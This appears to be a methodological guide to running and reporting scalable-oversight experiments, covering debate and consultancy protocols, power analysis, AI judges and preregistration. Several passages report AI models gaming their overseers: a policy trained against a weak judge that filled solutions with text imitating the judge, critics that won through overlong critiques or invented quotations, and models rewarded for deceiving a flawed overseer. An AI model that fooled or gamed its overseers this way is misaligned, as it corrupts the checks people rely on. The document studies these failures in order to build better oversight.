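A study's reported power usually applies to one particular test. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to have 85% power to detect a small effect, a Cohen's d of 0.2 (a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 4 percentage points here). That test compared all participants' final accuracy with the model's fixed 75%. Comparing the two protocols is harder because each group has only half of the participants and both averages are uncertain. The study had only about 28% power to detect a 4-point difference between people who had read the model's arguments for both answers and those who had not.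 The observed difference was 4 points, so it is not surprising that it was not significant.

Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people for 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs, which they called the most demanding effect. They recruited 507. In their software, G\*Power, "medium" meant f = 0.25, where f measures the variation between group averages relative to the variation within groups. This is a very large effect when answers are either right or wrong and accuracy is near 50%. With only two protocols, debate's advantage over consultancy would have to differ by about 50 percentage points between the two belief groups, for example by being 25 points better in one group and 25 points worse in the other.

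The table below puts the studies on the same scale. The figures for Michael and colleagues assume that the verdicts are independent, and those for Recchia and colleagues use the spread of participants' scores.

| Comparison | Size of the two groups | Difference detectable with 80% power | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate against consultancy | 154 and 96 verdicts | 15 points | 10 points |
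| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debate against consultancy | 87 and 76 verdicts | 18 points | −2 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1, arguments for both answers | 96 and 96 people, 4 verdicts each | 8 points | 4 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2, research guidance | About 53 and 53 people, 48 verdicts each | 3 points | −1 point |
| Carro and colleagues, final accuracy after debate against consultancy | 92 and 80 people, 1 verdict each | 21 points | 9 points |

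Carro and colleagues divided 507 participants among five conditions, so the comparison between debate and consultancy used only 172 of them. That comparison had about a one in four chance of detecting a 10-point advantage. The before-and-after test within the debate group was more sensitive because it compared participants with themselves.

Recchia and colleagues' second study had only 106 people but was by far the most sensitive. They planned for 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 points between participants. The actual standard deviations were less than half that, so taking 48 verdicts from each person reduced precision very little.

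A small experiment may miss a trick that is rare but effective. Barnes and Christiano worried about obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that nobody can locate. Irving wrote in an online comment that later oversight experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little empirical work on its details had followed. He did not specify how the experiments were underpowered, but he called for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe such arguments.

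A simple calculation supports the call for special datasets. Suppose obfuscated arguments appear in 2% of debates and win 80% of the time, while judges are right in 84% of the other debates. Average accuracy falls from 84% to 82.7%, and detecting that drop would take about 13,000 debates in each of two groups. If the experimenter instead asks debaters to use these arguments, accuracy in those debates is 20%. Fifteen such debates and fifteen ordinary ones would be enough to detect the difference more than 90% of the time.

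### Simulating power before collecting data

Power formulas become unwieldy when judges and questions both vary, some judges guess, and the planned analysis has several terms, but simulation handles all of this. As MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes, the researcher generates random data for many imaginary studies, runs the planned analysis on each, and calculates power as the share of studies that produce a significant result.

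For an oversight experiment, the researcher first chooses plausible values for accuracy under each protocol and for the variation between judges and between questions. The program then draws a set of judges and questions, calculates the probability that each verdict is right, and decides each one at random. This short program in R, a statistics language, does so for judges who each give ten verdicts under each protocol:

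```r
library(lme4)

study <- function(judges, questions, gain) {
  d <- expand.grid(judge = 1:judges, trial = 1:20)
  d$debate <- d$trial %% 2
  d$question <- ave(d$trial, d$judge,
                    FUN = function(t) sample(questions, length(t)))
  skill <- rnorm(judges, 0, 0.45)      # differences between judges
  ease  <- rnorm(questions, 0, 0.85)   # differences between questions
  extra <- rnorm(questions, 0, 0.50)   # debate helps more on some questions
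  logodds <- 1.05 + skill[d$judge] + ease[d$question] +
             (gain + extra[d$question]) * d$debate
  d$right <- rbinom(nrow(d), 1, plogis(logodds))
  fit <- glmer(right ~ debate + (1 | judge) + (debate || question),
               data = d, family = binomial)
  summary(fit)$coefficients["debate", 4] < 0.05
}

mean(replicate(1000, study(judges = 25, questions = 50, gain = 0.6)))
```

The figure for judges comes from Michael and colleagues' estimates, and the one for question difficulty from Recchia and colleagues' second study. The figure for how much debate's benefit varies between questions is a guess, as it usually is before a pilot, so the researcher should try several values. With a thousand simulated studies, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The workshop notes *Power Analyses* give further examples in R, including models for right-or-wrong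 answers and designs that cross participants with test items.

The researcher can check the analysis by setting the gain to zero, after which about 5% of the simulated studies should be significant. If 15% are, the analysis is treating related verdicts as independent. They can also add a share of guessed verdicts, or give able judges a larger gain and test for the interaction.

Simulation also shows whether the planned analysis will run. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had planned models with separate terms for participants and questions, but each participant answered only four questions. Some of the models failed to converge and others could not separate the sources of variation, so the researchers reported simpler models alongside them. A trial run on simulated data might have revealed this before recruitment, when they could still have planned to ask each participant more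 questions.

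## AI judges as stand-ins for people

Testing whether a protocol depends on the judge's ability can take thousands of verdicts, more than most researchers can afford to buy from people. An AI judge supplies them cheaply and does not tire. Models also come in a range of strengths, so an experimenter can set the judge's ability by choosing a model instead of estimating it from a noisy pretest.

Thousands of verdicts from one model still come from a single judge. If debate's advantage varies between models with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average advantage across four models has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many verdicts each model gives.

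### Weak models judging strong ones

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models to judge debates on nine sets of two-option questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, all now long out of date.

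Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the same judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. Compared with that baseline, debate helped every judge except the weakest when an article was hidden from the judge. Results were mixed on the five text-only datasets where nothing was hidden.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
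| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, as the threshold model would predict, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger debater to learn from. Debate may therefore help only when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak, though the evidence for this is limited because only one of the four judges improved significantly. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that judging a debate was an unfamiliar task for these models because developers had trained them mainly to answer questions. If so, an AI judge can have a participant shortfall too, and training the same model on debates might reduce it.

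They then examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the real flaw. The judge was at fault in only three of the 12 debates about common misconceptions. Of the other nine, six had ambiguous questions, two had an honest debater who argued poorly, and one needed outside information to settle. The same judge and protocol thus failed for mostly different reasons on the two sets of questions, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown this.

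### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict which judges debate would help. In their version of debate, one copy of a model proposes a solution, another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see each problem in full.

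They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
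| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

These gains depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two code pairs without a gain, the critic was no better at this than a judge who saw only the solution. The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict the gains. On code, it was smallest in the only pair that benefited.

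The judges in those two pairs also worked through problems themselves less often after debate than after consultancy. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of them after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. In the three successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed verdicts after debate.

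In the same two pairs, the critic had nothing to add, which is a weakness of the debater, and the judge summarised the critic instead of checking it, which is a weakness of the judge. We therefore can't tell which one prevented a gain, and Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A follow-up test would be easy to run with AI judges. An experimenter could give gpt-oss-20B critiques from a much better critic, and if it still did not benefit, the judge would be the likelier cause.

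The wording of the judge's prompt mattered almost as much as the protocol. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better under consultancy. Experimenters should try several prompts before concluding that a model can't use a protocol.

### Weakening one judge on purpose

Two models of different strength also differ in their training and behavior. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, avoided this problem by weakening a single judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text imitating the judge or a critic.

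Training a critic alongside it largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak instead of declining. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. A critic helped this judge, and adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further, almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference. A change of protocol can therefore make up for part of a judge's weakness, and an experimenter who tested only the normal judge would have dropped the rebuttal.

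Training also lets a critic search for tricks for much longer than people could. When critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won almost every time by writing long ones, which the judge tended to reward. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations.

### Overseers with built-in flaws

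In an experiment based on the party game Codenames, researchers replaced the judge with a short program and wrote its flaws themselves. A language model receives six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A second program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The clue's true score is the number of good words guessed. The judge estimates this score from repeated comparisons of which of two words is closer to the clue.

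| Flaw in the overseer | Protocol that makes up for it |
|---|---|
| Laziness: it does not go through the good words | Consultancy, in which the model lists the good words that its clue should reach |
| Negligence: it overlooks some of the bad words | Critiques, in which another model names a bad word that the guesser would choose too early |
| Bias: it misjudges how close a word is to the clue | Neither |

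Suppose the clue is "water", the model claims it will lead the guesser to "boat", and one of the bad words is "ice". A negligent overseer might never consider "ice". Once a critic claims that the guesser would choose "ice" before "boat", the overseer only has to compare those two words. The critique doesn't help if the overseer is biased and gets that comparison wrong.

When an overseer's flaw is known, the experimenter can separate the protocol's failures from the overseer's by running the same protocol with the flaw removed. The score with a flawless overseer is the protocol limit, and any further loss due to the overseer is the participant shortfall. When a protocol compensated for a flaw, training went exactly as it did with a flawless overseer, so the participant shortfall was zero. But with a flawless overseer, the model reached about 3.3 good words per clue without any protocol and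 2.95 with critiques, even though the critique run had twice as many training steps. That loss came from the protocol, although longer training might have reduced it.

The researchers also rewarded the model for deceiving the overseer. Its reward was

overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − flawless overseer's score),

where a larger α makes deception more profitable. With no protocol and an overseer that ignored one bad word, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's score by only 0.05. Under consultancy, the true score fell by only about 0.3, even though the overseer was more negligent and α was 0.75. Consultancy does not correct negligence, but it seems to have made the flaw harder to exploit.

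This clarity comes from the experimenters deciding in advance what could go wrong. The table of flaws and remedies follows from the code, so the experiment could not have contradicted it. A real judge may be negligent and biased at once, more so when tired, and in ways nobody has listed. The simulation shows how critiques would help someone who overlooks things but compares words perfectly. It does not show whether people are like that, and the researchers called for more study of how people are biased in their final judgements.

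### Rewarding honest agents instead of accurate judges

Most of these studies score a protocol by how accurately the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure, because a judge who accepts every answer from a mostly truthful system will be accurate without overseeing anything.

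They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much an AI agent gains by arguing for the truth:

log(p₁) − log(p₀).

The measure is ln p₁ − ln p₀, where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after the agent argues for it, and p₀ is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after the agent argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. A judge who accepts everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is zero. The measure also doesn't depend on an assumption about how often an agent would lie, which makes it easier to compare protocols such as consultancy and open consultancy.

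The measure still depends on the judge, because both probabilities are the judge's own. When two equally able debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we call the agent, so p₀ is 1 − p₁. A careful judge who gives the right answer a probability of 90% produces a score of 2.2, while a careless judge who reads the same debate and says 60% produces 0.4. A low score, like low accuracy, could therefore come from either a flawed protocol or a weak judge.

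Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions with one judge, GPT-4o mini. They used a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. The judge alone scored 1.24, debate about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3. The best debate score corresponds to an average probability of 86% on the right answer, compared with 81% for the judge alone. A one-sided argument without questions from the judge scored 1.23, so asking questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. A person might use the questions better, which could change the ranking of protocols.

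The published scores are averages over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at a protocol's worst scores, which would come closer to testing the robustness claim.

### Debates that helped people but not most models

Carro and colleagues had eight AI models judge the debates that raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
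|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

The facts were probably in the models' training data, which may be why the models gained less from debate than people did. But prior knowledge can't explain why some models got worse. The contrast is also smaller in log-odds than in percentage points. GPT-5.2 gained 6 points and people gained 16, but in log-odds the gains were 0.52 and 0.66.

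For two of the small models, the order of the arguments explains much of the decline. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second, and Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. The arguments were the same in both orders, so the gap is a fault in the judges. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when Carro and colleagues tested it with prompted beliefs.

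In separate runs, the researchers instructed each model to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic, to bring the models' starting accuracy down to about 50%.

| AI judge | With a true belief, before and after | With a false belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
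| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

When assigned a false belief, two of the models became less accurate after the debate, whereas people who actually held such beliefs improved by 24 points. This may be because of the prompt, which instructed the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept a false answer may have been following the first instruction. The assigned beliefs were also stronger than real ones. The models' first answers on the specific question matched their general beliefs 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

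An experimenter could separate role-play from poor judgement by asking the model after each debate both which side had the better evidence and what a person with the assigned belief would conclude. If the model usually answers the first question correctly, it understood the debates, and its false verdicts come from the role.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the ability gap between judge and debaters is moderate, as in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models too far below them. But people did benefit from debate, even though their gap was presumably the largest. The condition that Elasky and colleagues found is also hard to check here, because Carro and colleagues did not report how accurately the debaters answered the questions.

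### Choosing what to test on people

AI judges are good for finding faults that a researcher can then confirm by reading the transcript, such as an ambiguous question, an invented quotation or a critic that wins by writing more. They can also reduce the number of human verdicts a study needs. Testing eight versions of the debate rules with 256 human verdicts each would take 2,048 verdicts, but if AI judges first picked out the two most promising versions, testing those would take only 512.

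Low accuracy with AI judges is a poor reason to drop a protocol. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debates helped people but produced no significant improvement in seven of the eight models. A researcher who had screened the protocol with any of those seven might never have tried it on people. It is safer to keep versions that failed for unknown reasons and drop only those with an identifiable fault.

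Good results with AI judges don't necessarily carry over to people. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable system may fail in different ways. Prompts and word limits poorly reproduce the effects of boredom, payment or an hour of practice on people, so researchers need human participants to measure the protocol limit for human judges. But if developers use an older model to supervise a newer one, the AI judge is no longer a stand-in for a person, and its results bear directly on the deployment claim.

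For any other use, the experimenter can check whether the AI judge is a suitable stand-in by having people judge a random sample of the same transcripts. Suppose the AI judge and the majority of a human panel are each wrong on 40 of 200 debates. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 8 of the same debates. The AI judge's errors would help to identify debates that mislead people if the overlap were 25, but not if it were near 8.

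## Reaching and reporting a verdict

An experimenter has to decide whether the protocol or the participants held accuracy down. It helps to see how accuracy changes with the judges' ability, training and pay, and with the skill of the liars, because average accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Cheapest next test |
|---|---|---|---|
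| Low accuracy at every ability level | The protocol does not give judges what they need | Even the best judges in the study were too weak to benefit | Show the failed transcripts to a few exceptional judges, with no time limit |
| Gains only among able judges | Weaker judges cannot follow the arguments | Able judges try harder or already knew more | Compare first answers and reading times in the existing data |
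| Gains that appear with training | The judges lacked practice | They learned the habits of these particular debaters | Test the trained judges on debates by a different AI model |
| Gains that appear with incentives | The judges were not trying | Paid judges secretly asked a chatbot | Repeat the paid condition with a few supervised judges |
| Failure only against skilled liars | The protocol rewards a dishonest strategy | Nobody had prepared the judges or the honest side for the trick | Explain the trick to both and replay the debates |
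| No gain over deference | Judges copy the AI, or spoil as many answers as they correct | The AI made too few errors for judges to catch | Separate the verdicts by whether the AI was right |

A pattern counts only if it is larger than what chance could easily produce. If debate's advantage could be anything from −10 to +15 points, the study fits none of these rows and the experimenter needs more data.

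Several rows can apply at once, so the order of the checks matters. The answer key comes first because a faulty key distorts every later figure. Attention comes before ability because careless judges can easily look like weak ones.

### An invented study from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether debate can help capable judges check an AI system's answers about tenancy law. It recruits 100 online workers and writes 200 two-option questions, chosen so that the AI is wrong on 40% of them. Each worker judges 20 questions after reading a debate and 20 under open consultancy, in balanced order. Workers give a first answer to each question before seeing any arguments. The team decides in advance that a difference of less than 5 percentage points would not matter.

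Judges score 54% unaided, 63% with debate and 63% with open consultancy. The AI alone scores 60%, and experts score 86%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between debate and open consultancy runs from −4 to +4 points, so the two protocols pass an equivalence test and debate looks like a clear failure.

| Verdicts included | Debate | Open consultancy | Debate's advantage (95% interval) |
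|---|---|---|---|
| All judges and questions | 63% | 63% | 0 points (−5 to 5) |
| Without 20 faulty questions | 65% | 64% | 1 point (−4 to 6) |
| Also without 20 inattentive judges | 69% | 65% | 4 points (−1 to 9) |
| Stronger half of the remaining judges | 78% | 66% | 12 points (6 to 18) |
| Weaker half of the remaining judges | 60% | 64% | −4 points (−11 to 3) |

The intervals allow for debate's advantage varying between questions and between judges.

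The team first has two lawyers who have not seen the judges' verdicts check the questions independently, and both reject the official answer to 20 of them. Without those questions, the baseline accuracy, measured on other experts, rises from 86% to 95%, but accuracy with debate rises little.

Inattentive judges made debate look worse than open consultancy. Twenty judges failed at least two of three attention checks during a pretest, before they saw either protocol. They scored 50% with debate and 60% with open consultancy, because a judge who isn't reading can copy the AI's answer in open consultancy but can only guess in a debate.

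The team then splits the other 80 judges at the median score on the pretest, which asked them to assess 100 short arguments on unrelated subjects. Debate helps the stronger half by 12 points and may harm the weaker half. The two effects differ by 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 24. Both halves scored about the same before reading any arguments and spent about the same time reading, so prior knowledge and effort are unlikely to explain the difference.

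To compare debate with copying the AI's answers, the team separates the questions the AI got wrong from those it got right. On the questions it got wrong, the stronger judges were right 72% of the time with debate and 30% with open consultancy. On those it got right, they scored 82% with debate and 90% with open consultancy. Debate helped them catch more of the AI's errors but also led them to reject more of its correct answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time and these rates stayed the same, the stronger judges would score 81% with debate and 84% with open consultancy, while copying the AI would score 90%. At these rates, debate beats copying only if the AI is wrong on more than about 20% of questions.

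Finally, the team gives practice with feedback to a random half of the weaker judges. On new debates, the trained judges score 72% and the untrained ones 61%, a difference of 11 points (2 to 20). Practice therefore removes at least some of their weakness.

The possibility claim holds for the stronger judges, on questions that the AI often gets wrong. The deployment claim fails for unscreened workers, who gained about 1 point on the sound questions. It would fail for anyone if the AI were usually right. The robustness claim is untested because nobody searched for a lie that would win.

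The first debate score was 32 points below the 95% that experts reached on sound questions. Faulty questions account for 2 of those points, inattentive judges for 4 and weaker judges for 9. The other 17 points, from 78% to 95%, could still be due to the protocol or to the judges, because judges who are stronger still might score higher.

### What to fix before collecting data

These checks are convincing only if the team chose them in advance. A team that tried ten unrelated ways of dividing the judges would have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, lets readers see which analyses the team chose in advance.

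| Decision | In the invented study | Risk of deciding later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Debate can help able judges | A failed deployment claim turns into a successful possibility claim |
| Smallest effect that matters | 5 points | Any non-significant result passes for "no effect" |
| Exclusion rules | Two of three attention checks failed, or two lawyers reject the official answer | Researchers drop judges or questions until the result improves |
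| Stopping rule | 100 judges, with no testing before the last one finishes | Testing after each fifth of the data raises false positives from 5% to about 14% |
| Ability measure | Score on 100 arguments, before either protocol | The protocol affects the ability score |
| Analysis | One main comparison, one model, and a simpler model in case the first fails | Researchers choose whichever model gives a significant result |

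*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers most of these decisions in its 33 guidelines. It also recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. By that standard, the improvement after debate that Carro and colleagues found (p = 0.028) would be only suggestive. In the earlier example of 84% against 74%, the stricter threshold would reduce power with 256 verdicts under each protocol from 80% to 50%, and restoring it would take about 435 under each. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

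### What went wrong with a preregistered plan

Recchia and colleagues preregistered both studies in *Confirmation bias*, but in the first study their planned model of accuracy failed to converge. That left only a simpler model, which treated each person's four answers as unrelated, for testing whether seeing arguments for both answers improved accuracy. Both the planned and the simpler model did produce estimates for the probability people gave to the right answer, and neither showed a clear benefit from the arguments (p = 0.35 and 0.38).

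The researchers also dropped their plan to recruit only people who had already taken a reasoning test, because too few came back. They opened the study to others and gave the reasoning tests after the main task. The scores may therefore partly reflect tiredness from questioning a chatbot, which makes them a weaker measure of ability than pretest scores.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues planned simple main tests and specified in advance when they would switch to simpler versions of the secondary models. This time the problem was that after 67 people had finished, they decided the instructions and incentives were inadequate and changed both for the remaining 39. Participants with research guidance did worse than the others before the change (72% against 74%, p = 0.027) but not after it (75% against 74%, p = 0.54).

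The new pay scheme came with new instructions, and the two waves' results differ by little more than chance would produce (p is roughly 0.1, calculated from the published figures), so the results don't show that better pay removed a harm. Testing the effect of pay would require randomly assigning the two pay schemes within a single wave.

### Lessons from trials of AI assistance

The same ambiguity arises in trials that measure whether access to AI improves people's work, often called human uplift studies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks, half with only the internet and half with AI systems as well. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks.

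The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. They could not tell whether the AI systems were less useful to novices than their test scores suggested or whether the novices were bad at getting help from them. Partial progress was more informative, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Oversight experiments could similarly record whether a judge found the decisive evidence, even when the final verdict was wrong. A pilot large enough to estimate the success rate would also help.

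Testing the AI alone can narrow down the cause. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Yet the AI systems often did better alone than the novices did with their help. This points to participant weakness in those cases, because the AI could give better answers than people obtained or accepted from it. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so their habits may not be typical.

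AI systems may also change while a study is running. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can remain fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing system. The update can bias the comparison if some participants use the old version and others use the new one.

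The evaluation organisation METR, which was involved in the biology trial, counted four new frontier models launched during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group two new models as they came out. In debate experiments, researchers can easily avoid such changes by generating all the debates in advance with one model version and storing them. For live conversations, they need either a fixed version or a schedule that uses both protocols equally every week.

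Participants may also be weak because they lack skill at using AI. A judge may weigh arguments well but not know how to question a chatbot. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested measuring this skill at recruitment, balancing it between groups and offering introductory training. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. An oversight experiment can also avoid the problem by using finished debates, which require no skill with chatbots.

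Cost limits how many of these checks researchers can run. According to METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so adding another AI model would have been relatively cheap once the participants were there. The same probably applies to adding a second protocol or a training condition to an oversight experiment. Adding either one later means recruiting new people, who may be more used to AI by then.

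The unaided baseline is also becoming harder to measure. In a study of software developers, METR (2026) randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that its estimate of AI's effect was unreliable. Judges might also drop out if they have to work unaided for a whole session. Asking everyone for a first answer before each debate or conversation makes this less likely.

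### What a paper must report

Papers often omit the details needed to interpret human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for AI systems that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Without that information, readers can't tell whether people who scored poorly lacked ability or time.

Existing checklists help only partly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, covers the number, qualifications and recruitment of human participants, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared 22 methodological concerns with the checklists of ACL and NeurIPS, two major AI research venues, and found that ACL's addressed 8 and NeurIPS's addressed 6.

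To let readers separate protocol failure from participant weakness, a paper on a human oversight experiment should report:

- the claim it tests, the smallest difference that would matter, and the preregistered plan with every departure from it;
- the accuracy of guessing, unaided judges, the AI alone, always copying the AI, and experts, on the same questions if possible;
- how many official answers the experts disputed;
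- how the researchers recruited, screened, trained and paid the judges, and how many people each exclusion rule removed from each condition;
- time limits, time spent, permitted reference material, and any checks for secret chatbot use;
- how and when the researchers measured ability, and accuracy at each ability level under each protocol;
- accuracy from the first trials to the last, with any feedback the judges received;
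- how many of the AI's wrong answers the judges corrected, and how many of its right answers they rejected;
- who the debaters were, what they could see, what they earned for winning, and how hard anyone searched for a winning lie;
- the exact AI versions, dates and prompts, including any changes during the study;
- the numbers of judges, questions and verdicts, with confidence intervals that allow for differences between judges and between questions;
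- the anonymised verdicts and full transcripts, so that other researchers can show the failed debates to better judges.
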